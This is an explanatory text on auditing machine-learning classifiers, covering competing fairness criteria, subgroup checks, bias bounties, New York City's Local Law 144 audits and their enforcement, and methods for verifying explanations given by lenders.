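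The researchers measured how often REX scored a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen poor one. Across five datasets, it did so 67 to 99 per cent of the time, outperforming every rival method. On recordings of brain activity during sleep, REX's figure was 77 per cent, while ranking cases by the classifier's confidence gave only 24 per cent, far worse than guessing. Confidence in a prediction is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its explanation. The tests used simulated human judgements and measured how well REX sorts explanations, not whether people then make better decisions.

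The difference matters for classifier B, which applies its list of districts to everyone with full confidence. A rule based on confidence would therefore never hand over Clarke's application. Loan officers might mark all of B's explanations as poor, because each cites only the district. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest that a developer could set the abstention rate to match the share of poor explanations in the training data. At that rate, B would hand over every application, and the bank would in effect have stopped using it.

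## Fairness checks by an external evaluator

Explanations often fail to alert risk committees and loan officers to a classifier's faults. A bank or a regulator can also have an outsider test the classifier's decisions directly. An external evaluator is a procedure E that takes access to a classifier f and a stated criterion φ, and returns a verdict:

$$E(f, \varphi) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

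Access may mean permission to send the classifier queries, or only a file of its past decisions.

The criterion concerns the classifier's outputs, so the evaluator doesn't need to understand how the classifier works. The evaluator can count how many men and women a bank approves, whether the bank uses a three-line rule or a network with millions of parameters. A developer can therefore submit a classifier for testing while keeping its formula secret.

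However, the evaluator's verdict is only as good as the fairness criterion it is based on. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (Baumann and Rumberger, 2018) describes a test that switches only the group in a person's data and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Classifier B, which approves people by district, would pass this test for race because race isn't one of its inputs. It would pass even if everyone in the listed districts were white. This is one reason to compare outcomes across whole groups.

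### Three criteria

Let G be an applicant's group. Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the classifier approves the loan.

- *Demographic parity* requires the same approval rate in every group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | G) must not depend on G.
- *Equalized odds*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires the classifier to approve the same share of repayers in every group, and the same share of people who would not repay. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, G) must not depend on G.
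- *Equal precision* requires approved applicants to be equally likely to repay whatever their group, so P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G) must not depend on G.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In the first group 60 would repay, and in the second 30 would. In both groups, the classifier approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 10 per cent of the rest.

| | First group | Second group |
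|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Others approved | 4 of 40 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| All approvals | 52 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| Precision | 48 of 52 (92%) | 24 of 31 (77%) |

Equalized odds holds exactly, but equal precision and demographic parity fail. Demographic parity fails because the second group's approval rate is only 0.60 times the first group's. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a guideline called the four-fifths rule. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), the federal agency that uses the rule calls it "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal standard for discrimination. Whether an evaluator accepts this classifier therefore depends on which of the three criteria they use.

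### Why the criteria conflict

A more accurate classifier would not necessarily solve the problem. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of repayers whom the classifier approves, and w the share of the others whom it wrongly approves. Among the group's approved applicants, the ratio of repayers to others is

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{w}.$$

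Equalized odds gives both groups the same t/w, the approval rate for repayers divided by the approval rate for defaulters, which here is 8. But the odds of repayment, p/(1 − p), are 1.5 in the first group and 0.43 in the second, so the first group has 12 approved repayers for each approved defaulter and the second has only 3.4. If the classifier approves any repayers, precision can be equal only when both groups repay at the same rate or when no defaulters are approved (w = 0).

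Chouldechova derived an equivalent formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), a study of rearrest predictors such as COMPAS. ProPublica had objected that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that the high-risk label was about equally precise for both groups. Because the groups had different rearrest rates, no imperfect classifier could have had both equal precision and equal error rates across them.

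Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. Suppose a program gives each applicant a probability of repayment. They ask for calibration, which means, for example, that 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 repay, in either group. They also ask that repayers have the same average score in both groups, s₁, and that non-repayers have the same average score in both groups, s₀. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its repayment rate, so for each group

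$$p = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_1}.$$

The last fraction is the same for both groups, so p must be the same too. The one exception is a perfect program, which gives every repayer 1 and everyone else 0, making the fraction 0/0.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a simpler reason. A group's approval rate is pt + (1 − p)w, so under equalized odds the gap in approval rates between the two groups is the difference in p multiplied by t − w. In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. The gap is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or the classifier approves repayers and non-repayers at the same rate.

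### Who chooses, and on what grounds

Somebody therefore has to choose a criterion, and each choice disadvantages different people. The bank could equalise precision by cutting wrongful approvals in the second group from 7 to 2, but it would need better information about that group to do so without also turning away some of its repayers. It could reach demographic parity by approving 52 people in the second group, but at least 22 of them would not repay, and a default can hurt the borrower as well as the bank. If it instead approved only 31 people in the first group, it would refuse at least 29 who would have repaid.

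Baumann and Rumberger distinguish two ideals of equal opportunity that bear on this choice, and an evaluator cannot tell from the bank's files which ideal is right. Formal equality of opportunity gives people the same chance if they are alike in every relevant respect. If the relevant respects are willingness and ability to repay, equalized odds comes close to this. Substantive equality of opportunity lets people with the same talents and ambition achieve the same outcome in life. Someone who holds the substantive ideal will ask why only 30 in 100 members of the second group would repay, and may think that a lender should not pass on the effects of earlier disadvantage.

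The available data may limit which fairness criteria the evaluator can choose. Demographic parity requires only the decisions and each person's group, and precision also requires the repayment records of people who received loans. Equalized odds requires knowing whether the 48 and 69 people the bank declined would have repaid, which is unknown because the bank never lent to them. The evaluator has to estimate this, or persuade the bank to approve some applicants at random and wait to see whether they repay.

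### Small groups and missing answers

Even a simple approval ratio is uncertain when it comes from a small sample. If r₁ and r₂ are the approval rates of n₁ and n₂ people, a standard approximation to the 95 per cent interval for their ratio is

$$\frac{r_2}{r_1}\times\exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-r_1}{n_1 r_1}+\frac{1-r_2}{n_2 r_2}}\right).$$

The observed ratio of 0.60 is well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but with 100 people in each group its interval runs from 0.42 to 0.84, so these data don't quite exclude a true ratio above 0.8. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval would be 0.53 to 0.67. Equalized odds is harder to check because it divides each group again. The 80 per cent approval rate for the second group's repayers comes from only 30 people, and its interval is roughly 63 to 90 per cent.

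Often the evaluator doesn't know which group people belong to. Many employers do not track applicants' race and gender, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much difference the missing answers could make. If a program selected s of the n known members of a group, and x other people gave no answer, the group's true selection rate lies between

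$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

The lower limit assumes that all x people whose group is unknown belong to this group and that the program rejected them. The upper limit assumes that they belong to it and that the program selected them. Suppose a hiring program selects 45 of 100 known members of a group, and the most successful group has a selection rate of 50 per cent. The ratio of the two rates is 0.9, which seems fine. But if another 40 applicants left the question about their group blank, the ratio could be anything from 0.64 to 1.21.

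When the researchers applied these limits to published audits of real hiring tools, they found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

### Subgroups that single checks miss

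A classifier can treat men and women equally, and treat two ethnic groups equally, and still be very unfair to some combinations of the two. Here are invented figures for four groups of 100 applicants:

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Ethnic minority | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both ethnic groups | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

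The approval ratio is exactly 1 for sex and exactly 1 for ethnicity. But for minority men compared with majority men, it is 0.25.

Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2017) call this problem fairness gerrymandering, in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They propose that for every subgroup g in some large collection,

$$P(g)\cdot\big|P(\hat Y=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid g)\big| \le \gamma,$$

where γ is the largest unfairness the evaluator will tolerate. Minority men are a quarter of the applicants, and their approval rate is 30 points below the average, so the left side is 0.075. Multiplying by the size of the subgroup allows larger gaps in smaller subgroups, about which the data say less.

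Checking four combinations is easy. But 20 yes-or-no attributes define 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, subgroups, since a subgroup can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each attribute. Kearns and colleagues proved that a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist, because finding a badly treated subgroup is equivalent to finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions slightly better than a constant guess. Computer scientists call this task weak agnostic learning and believe it is intractable in the worst case, even for rules that only join conditions with "and".

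Like other hardness results, this one describes the worst case, and a particular bank's classifier may be much easier to check. Kearns and colleagues suggest using ordinary learning programs to search for subgroups that the classifier treats unfairly. If a program finds one, the evaluator can confirm the unfairness by counting, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the classifier is fair.

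The evaluator should do the counting on fresh data, because a wide search also produces false alarms. Ten attributes give 59,049 subgroups. If a classifier treated them all alike and each had enough members to test, about 3,000 would still show a significant difference by chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

### Bias bounties

Software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws, and a bias bounty does the same for unfairness. Twitter ran one in 2021 for its image-cropping program, with written entries and human judges. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed a version in which a program does the judging:

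1. The developer lets outsiders use the current classifier f, and holds back some labelled data.
2. An outsider submits a rule g that picks out a group, and a model h that is supposed to make fewer mistakes on that group.
3. The program uses the held-back data to measure the group's share of the population, μ, and the reduction in its error rate, Δ. It accepts the claim if μΔ is at least ¾ε, where the developer has chosen ε in advance.
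4. The new classifier uses h for anyone in the group and f for everyone else. On the held-back data, the overall error rate falls by μΔ.

The evaluator must identify a group on which the classifier does badly and supply a model that does better on that group. This requirement excludes complaints that nobody could fix. For instance, a face-recognition program will do badly on pictures of covered faces, but perhaps no program could do better.

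Suppose an outsider notices that B declines people like Clarke, the engineer with a good income in an unlisted district. The outsider submits this group together with the model "approve". If such people make up 15 per cent of applicants, and B is wrong about 90 per cent of them while the new model is wrong about 10 per cent, then μΔ is 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.12, and the bank's error rate falls by 12 percentage points. But if the held-back data came from the bank's original 1,000 applications, they would include nobody like Clarke, so the group's share would be zero and the program would reject a valid complaint.

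Outsiders can submit many claims and adapt each one to the earlier verdicts, so eventually one might pass by luck. The program limits this by revealing only whether it accepts each claim. It can also accept at most 2/ε claims, because every real improvement lowers the error rate, which cannot fall below zero. Few sequences of verdicts are therefore possible, and this allows Globus-Harris and colleagues to prove a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted claim is worth at least ε/2 on the whole population, and no rejected claim is worth ε or more. For up to U submissions, this requires a number of held-back cases of about

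$$n \ge \frac{65\,\ln(2U/\delta)}{\epsilon^3}.$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a thousand submissions require roughly 700,000 labelled cases, and a million require roughly 1.1 million. The researchers rightly emphasise that the number of submissions makes little difference. But few lenders could set aside 700,000 labelled cases, and halving ε multiplies the requirement by eight. A lender with less data could still run a bounty, but could not rely on this theorem.

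Groups can overlap, so an improvement for women might undo an earlier one for people under 30. A second version of the procedure deals with this by resubmitting earlier classifiers as candidates for each earlier group. The error rate of a group with share μ then never rises more than ε/μ above its previous lowest value.

The guarantee covers accuracy within each group, not equality between groups. The process stops when nobody can find a big enough improvement, and the result may violate all three fairness criteria. If nobody could improve on the classifier in the first table, the second group's approval ratio would stay at 0.60. The guarantee also applies only to the population the data came from. It doesn't help a group that the data misrepresent, or one for which the bank never recorded the most useful features. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that if a group's error rate stays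 high even though many people have tried to lower it, the developer probably needs better data about that group. And if the labels record biased decisions, an outsider can earn a bounty by reproducing the bias more accurately.

### A compulsory check in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most developed audit mandate among the American and European examples in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Employers and employment agencies may not use an automated tool to assess candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

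The auditor must calculate the share of candidates the tool selects for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Dividing each rate by the highest rate gives an *impact ratio*. For example, if a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The ratio measures demographic parity. The audit covers combinations that a check on single attributes would miss, but it leaves out age and disability. The auditor also doesn't have to find out which candidates would have done the job well, so the required figures don't measure equalized odds or precision.

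For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 are all men. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 will interview no women. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, one of the two firms that later carried out the most audits under the law, so they were criticising a measure their own firm would have to use.

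DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official list of questions and answers, states that the law requires no specific action based on an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. Under the definition of an external evaluator given above, the auditor therefore has something to measure but no criterion, and reports numbers without a verdict. Some auditors add their own verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues found one that declared whether tools had "passed", even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

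Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer who gives a recruiter's opinion and the tool's score equal weight can therefore avoid the audit. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't apply. Gerchick and colleagues credit the term for this, "null compliance", to Wright and colleagues, who searched for audits soon after the law took effect.

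### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city kept no public collection. By early November 2024 they had found 116, published by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, and this software often includes automated screening.

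Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, which is a good argument for checking combinations. These results also show that the audits can expose large disparities, but a low ratio may come from a handful of people, and DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance.

Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and they have often left out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. A percentage is a poor cut-off because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of people in the group. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor may ignore a group of nearly 2,000, which is plenty for a precise estimate, but with 500 applicants the auditor must calculate an impact ratio for a group of ten.

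The missing demographic data described earlier affected 83 per cent of the audits. DCWP forbids auditors to fill the gaps by inferring people's race or sex. This prevents errors from incorrect inferences, but it leaves auditors with only the data that applicants chose to disclose.

Sixteen per cent of the audit reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real decisions. Some of these tests were worthless because their results would look equally reassuring for a fair tool and an unfair one. In one, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, and in another, the data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

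Real data can mislead too, because the law lets auditors combine records from many employers and jobs. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for one job, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for another. The combined impact ratio is 1, but it is 0.5 for each job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the official guidance for ignoring this difference between combined and single-position ratios.

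The law permits many of these weaknesses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes explicit criteria for deciding whether a tool meets the law's requirements. It also argues that auditors need to check the company's governance and risk assessment before they can measure disparities rigorously enough. These changes would make audits more consistent but also more expensive.

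### How the city enforced the law

DCWP was an unlikely agency to judge these audits. In June 2025, its commissioner told a city council committee that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for the law. She said the agency had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

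The small number of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying. The New York State Comptroller examined the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached DCWP. An applicant may also not know that a tool was unfair, since applicants don't see how it treated other candidates.

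The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential problems, where DCWP had found one. DCWP had not used its own formal workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Employers who break the law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

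Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP has a new commissioner, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among the agency's priorities. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to commission audits and publish accurate ones. Without a minimum impact ratio, though, DCWP could penalise an employer for not having an audit, but not for continuing to use a tool with a poor audit result.

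## What explanations add to an outside audit

A fairness check uses only a classifier's answers. A bank could also give the evaluator an explanation with each answer, which might make faults easier to find. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) tries to measure how much easier by comparing the number of queries an evaluator needs with and without them.

### A model of an audit

In their model, a developer keeps a classifier h secret, and an auditor wants to know whether h has some property. The auditor knows what kind of classifier h is, such as a linear model or a decision tree, and the two sides agree in advance on a method of explanation. The auditor then sends inputs one at a time, and the developer returns h's answer to each and an explanation. Eventually the auditor stops and decides whether h has the property.

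A score s(h) between 0 and 1 measures how strongly the classifier has the property. An (ε, δ)-auditor must meet two conditions for every classifier of the given kind:

$$s(h) > \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{yes}) \ge 1-\delta, \qquad s(h) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{no}) = 1.$$

Such an auditor never flags a classifier that lacks the property, and the probability that it misses one that clearly has it is at most δ. The definition gives no guarantee for scores between 0 and ε, because a limited number of queries can't be guaranteed to reveal something that almost never happens.

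Queries can settle only what Yadav and colleagues call *testable* properties. A property is testable if any two classifiers that give the same output for every possible input also have the same score on that property. Whether changing an applicant's postcode can change a lender's decision is testable, but readability is not, because classifier A and an unreadable network that computes the same function make the same decision about every applicant.

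The audited property is feature sensitivity. A pair of inputs that differ in only one feature, such as the same loan applicant with a listed and an unlisted district, is *responsive* if the classifier gives them different answers. The score s(h) is the share of all such pairs that are responsive. It is 0 for A, which ignores districts, and 1 for B, which uses only the district, so a single pair would be enough to detect B's sensitivity. The audit is harder when a classifier uses the district for only a few applicants.

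Without explanations, the auditor can test pairs at random and say "yes" if any pair responds. If a share ε of pairs is responsive, the probability that m random pairs all fail to respond is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m},$$

which is at most δ once m reaches (1/ε) ln(1/δ). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that makes about 300 pairs, or 600 queries. For ε = 0.0001, it makes about 30,000 pairs. This method works for any classifier, so explanations are worth having only if they improve on it.

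### When one explanation is enough

For a linear classifier, one counterfactual can replace all 300 pairs. Here a counterfactual means the nearest input that gets the other answer, measured in a straight line. Suppose a lender describes each applicant by two numbers: u is income minus debt payments, in tens of thousands of pounds, and v is a rating of the applicant's district. The lender secretly approves anyone for whom 3u + 4v is at least 24. An applicant with u = 2 and v = 2 scores 14, which is ten points short. Here are three ways to gain those ten points:

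| Change | Increase in u | Increase in v | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances only | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 |
| District only | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both, in the ratio 3 to 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The last is the shortest possible, because the score rises fastest when each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so the nearest counterfactual always moves in the direction of the weights. The auditor sees that v has changed and says "yes". If the lender approved anyone with u of at least 3 and ignored districts, the nearest approved applicant would have u = 3 and the same v as before, and the auditor would say "no". One query answers the question with certainty, however rarely the district changes a decision. The auditor doesn't need to suspect the district beforehand, since the counterfactual shows the relative weight of every feature.

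The counterfactual also shows the auditor almost all of the lender's secret rule, because the line between approval and refusal passes through the counterfactual at right angles to the direction of the change. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between auditing and confidentiality and suggest cryptography as a remedy.

The result holds only if the classifier is linear, its features can take any value, and the counterfactual is the nearest one. Lenders may prefer counterfactuals that change as few features as possible, because applicants can act on them more easily. Such a counterfactual might change only u, and the auditor could not conclude from it that v has no weight. If the classifier is not linear, the nearest counterfactual for one applicant may leave out a feature that matters for another.

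### Anchors and decision paths

An *anchor* gives a range for each feature, and all or nearly all inputs within those ranges get the same answer. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves every income above some secret threshold. The lender approves an income of £50,000 and gives the anchor "£50,000 to £80,000". This is true, but the auditor could already infer it from the approval. The anchor "£35,000 to £60,000" would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the threshold is no higher than £35,000.

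An honest developer could give the useless kind of anchor every time, so in the worst case the auditor must learn the linear classifier from its answers alone. The number of queries this takes is roughly proportional to the number of features times log(1/ε).

For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the answer. If the feature is not on that path, the auditor changes one of the applicant's other details so that the next query takes a different branch. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore every path, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree. A tree with 1,001 nodes has 501 endpoints, and the feature might appear on the path to only one of them.

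Yadav and colleagues found that decision paths did far better than this on average. They trained trees on three public datasets and ran each audit 1,000 times. These are the results for the deepest trees:

| Data and feature | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest types, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
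| Credit defaults, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All of these trees contained the feature, so the experiment measured only how soon the auditor could say "yes". To say "no", an auditor would still have to explore the whole tree. The comparison also favours the paths, because the auditor who sees them says "yes" as soon as the feature appears, while random testing continues until an answer changes. A tree can branch on an applicant's sex and then give the same answer on both branches. If it never uses sex in any other way, its score is 0, but an auditor who relies on paths will wrongly say "yes".

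Anchors also helped more in experiments than in the worst case. On the income data, an auditor with typical anchors needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate a linear classifier's weights equally well. However, the researchers made these anchors themselves, as fixed-size boxes around each input, and a developer's anchors might help less.

Yadav and colleagues also describe a general strategy for an auditor who can list every classifier the developer might have. The auditor crosses off those that conflict with the answers and explanations so far, and always sends the query guaranteed to eliminate the most. The audit ends when all the remaining classifiers would get the same verdict. If the bank's classifier had to be A or B, the auditor would need to send only Clarke's application. Anyone who can learn a classifier exactly in T queries can therefore audit it in T queries, but an audit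 may finish much sooner.

### If the developer is dishonest

So far we have assumed that the developer tells the truth. But an honest explanation of a discriminatory decision is evidence against the lender, and researchers have repeatedly shown that explanations can be made to hide a model's bias.

A developer can escape any audit of this kind by answering every query with a different classifier from the one in use. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the classifier and answer the auditor's queries. Lying about the answers is harder if the auditor already has a record of some real decisions, but the explanations may still be false.

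Checking an explanation can cost more than doing without it. To check that an anchor holds for the share of inputs the developer claims, the auditor can sample n points from it. The estimated share will be wrong by Δ or more with a probability of at most

$$2e^{-2\Delta^2 n}.$$

For an error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, this requires about 18,400 queries for one anchor, whereas random testing needs 600 for the whole audit. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend random testing when the developer is likely to lie.

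An auditor can confirm with one query that a counterfactual changes the decision, but confirming that no nearer point does is harder. Suppose the lender with the rule 3u + 4v claims that the applicant's nearest counterfactual is the one that changes only finances, at a distance of 3.33, when the nearest is actually at a distance of 2. If the auditor tests random points within 3.33 of the applicant, about 14 per cent will be approved, so a handful of queries would probably show that the claim is false. With 100 features and the same two distances, fewer than one point in a billion would be approved, and random sampling would almost certainly miss them all.

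### Checking explanations against real decisions

Applicants who pool their letters from a lender cannot choose the queries at all. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor in this position, who has a random sample of cases with the classifier's answers and explanations. They treat an explanation of input x as a region Rₓ around x, together with a simple classifier gₓ that is supposed to match the real classifier f inside that region. The *local loss* is the share of cases in the region for which it fails to match:

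$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big].$$

The auditor chooses the largest local loss they would tolerate, and tries to estimate how many explanations exceed it.

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the total number of cases required grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. For any auditor with far fewer cases, there is some classifier and set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. If each region contains one applicant in 10,000, for example, the auditor needs 200,000 decisions to expect 20 in a given region.

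Regions tend to become tiny as the number of features grows. Suppose features are independent and evenly spread, and an explanation covers half the range of each. With 10 features, the region contains one applicant in 1,024. With 30, it contains about one in a billion, and finding 20 neighbours in it would require more than twice as many applicants as there are people alive.

Larger regions would not necessarily help, because a simple explanation may stop being accurate over them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three nested spheres in d dimensions, where the classifier gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other answer on the inner and outer ones. If a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere covers a ball around that point, either it is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With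 21 dimensions, that limit is about one case in 3.5 billion.

Like most lower bounds, the main theorem concerns the worst case. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be checked on tables with few columns, and their framework leaves out Shapley values, which don't come with a region. They conclude that applicants acting together can never guarantee that a lender's explanations are true, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. For instance, an auditor who can choose queries could put them all inside one region, but would have to invent realistic cases, which is much easier for loan applications than for photographs.

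They also stress that an explanation can pass this check and still be untrustworthy. For example, the false explanation that B judges income against debts would pass perfectly on the bank's test decisions.

### Explanations that are true but selective

A true explanation can also mislead. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that tells a rejected woman she would have been accepted with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have been accepted if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by its own standard it should have told her that instead.

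Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking by such a standard. The developer states which models and methods can produce explanations, and how to rank the results. An explanation for a given person is cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one for them.

An auditor who has all the code can rerun it and compare the results with the developer's explanations. In one test on census data, the developer claimed to rank counterfactuals by the number of changes but avoided those that changed sex or marital details. On the first ten people, the auditor found no discrepancy because many counterfactuals were tied. On the first 100, eight explanations were clearly worse than the best available. Even a full check cannot reveal alternatives that the developer tried and never disclosed.

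When an auditor has less access, random variation can hide cherry-picking. The method in these tests searches randomly, so repeated runs produce different counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other could change only non-sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so an auditor who looked only at that measure would have thought it the better run. In almost all realistic cases, an auditor who has only the explanations can't feasibly detect cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect it afterwards. For example, a regulator could require lenders to commit to a ranking rule before they see any explanations.

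### Proving that an explanation was computed correctly

Cryptography can enforce part of such a procedure. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender publishes a *commitment*, a string that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. Each decision then comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the lender computed a LIME explanation correctly from the committed model. The proof convinces the applicant of this without revealing anything else about the weights. LIME depends on random samples, so the applicant supplies part of the random number that generates them, which prevents the lender from choosing convenient ones.

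For neural networks with two layers of 16 units, the lender took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant took about 0.12 seconds to check it. These networks are tiny, but credit models can also be small. The method stops a lender from showing auditors one classifier and using another on applicants, as long as every decision comes with a proof tied to the same commitment. It also protects the lender's formula better than handing over the weights would. But it does not make LIME faithful or rule out a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations.

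### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

One could instead build a classifier whose only input is its explanation. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma et al., 2024) does this with three programs. Merlin selects a few features of the input, and Arthur must classify the input from those features alone. Morgana also selects features, but ones meant to make Arthur answer incorrectly. Arthur is not told which program made the selection and may answer "don't know".

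Morgana's role is to stop Merlin and Arthur from developing a code. Suppose they have to distinguish pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could select a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch shows whether the picture contains a boat or an island. Morgana defeats the code by selecting the sky in a picture of a boat. Arthur then does better to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to select part of the boat.

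An auditor can measure two error rates on test data. *Completeness* is at least 1 − ε_c if Arthur classifies at least that share of each class correctly from Merlin's features. *Soundness* means that Morgana fools Arthur in at most a share ε_s of either class. Wäldchen and colleagues use these to bound the average precision P of Merlin's features, which is the probability that another input with the same features belongs to the same class:

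$$P \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{k\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c + k\,\epsilon_s/b}, \qquad k = \frac{\kappa}{\alpha}.$$

Here b is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The other two quantities are assumptions about the data and the programs:

- κ measures a kind of correlation that lets uninformative features pass the test. Imagine that one class contains six pictures with a different fruit in each and one picture with six fish, while the other contains six pictures with one of those fish in each and one picture with all six fruits. Any particular fruit appears once in each class, so it says nothing about the class. Yet Arthur can take fruit as a sign of the first class and fish as a sign of the second, and be right about 12 pictures out of 14. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the other two. In this example κ is 6.
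- α compares how often Morgana succeeds with how often Merlin does, on inputs where the features Merlin uses are there to be found. If Morgana is a much weaker search program, α is small and a good soundness score means little.

Suppose the classes are equally large, Arthur is right 95 per cent of the time with Merlin's features, and Morgana fools Arthur 2 per cent of the time. The class of a random input is then worth one bit of information, and the bound guarantees the following:

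| k | Average precision at least | Information about the class at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.36 bits |
| 50 | 0.44 | none |

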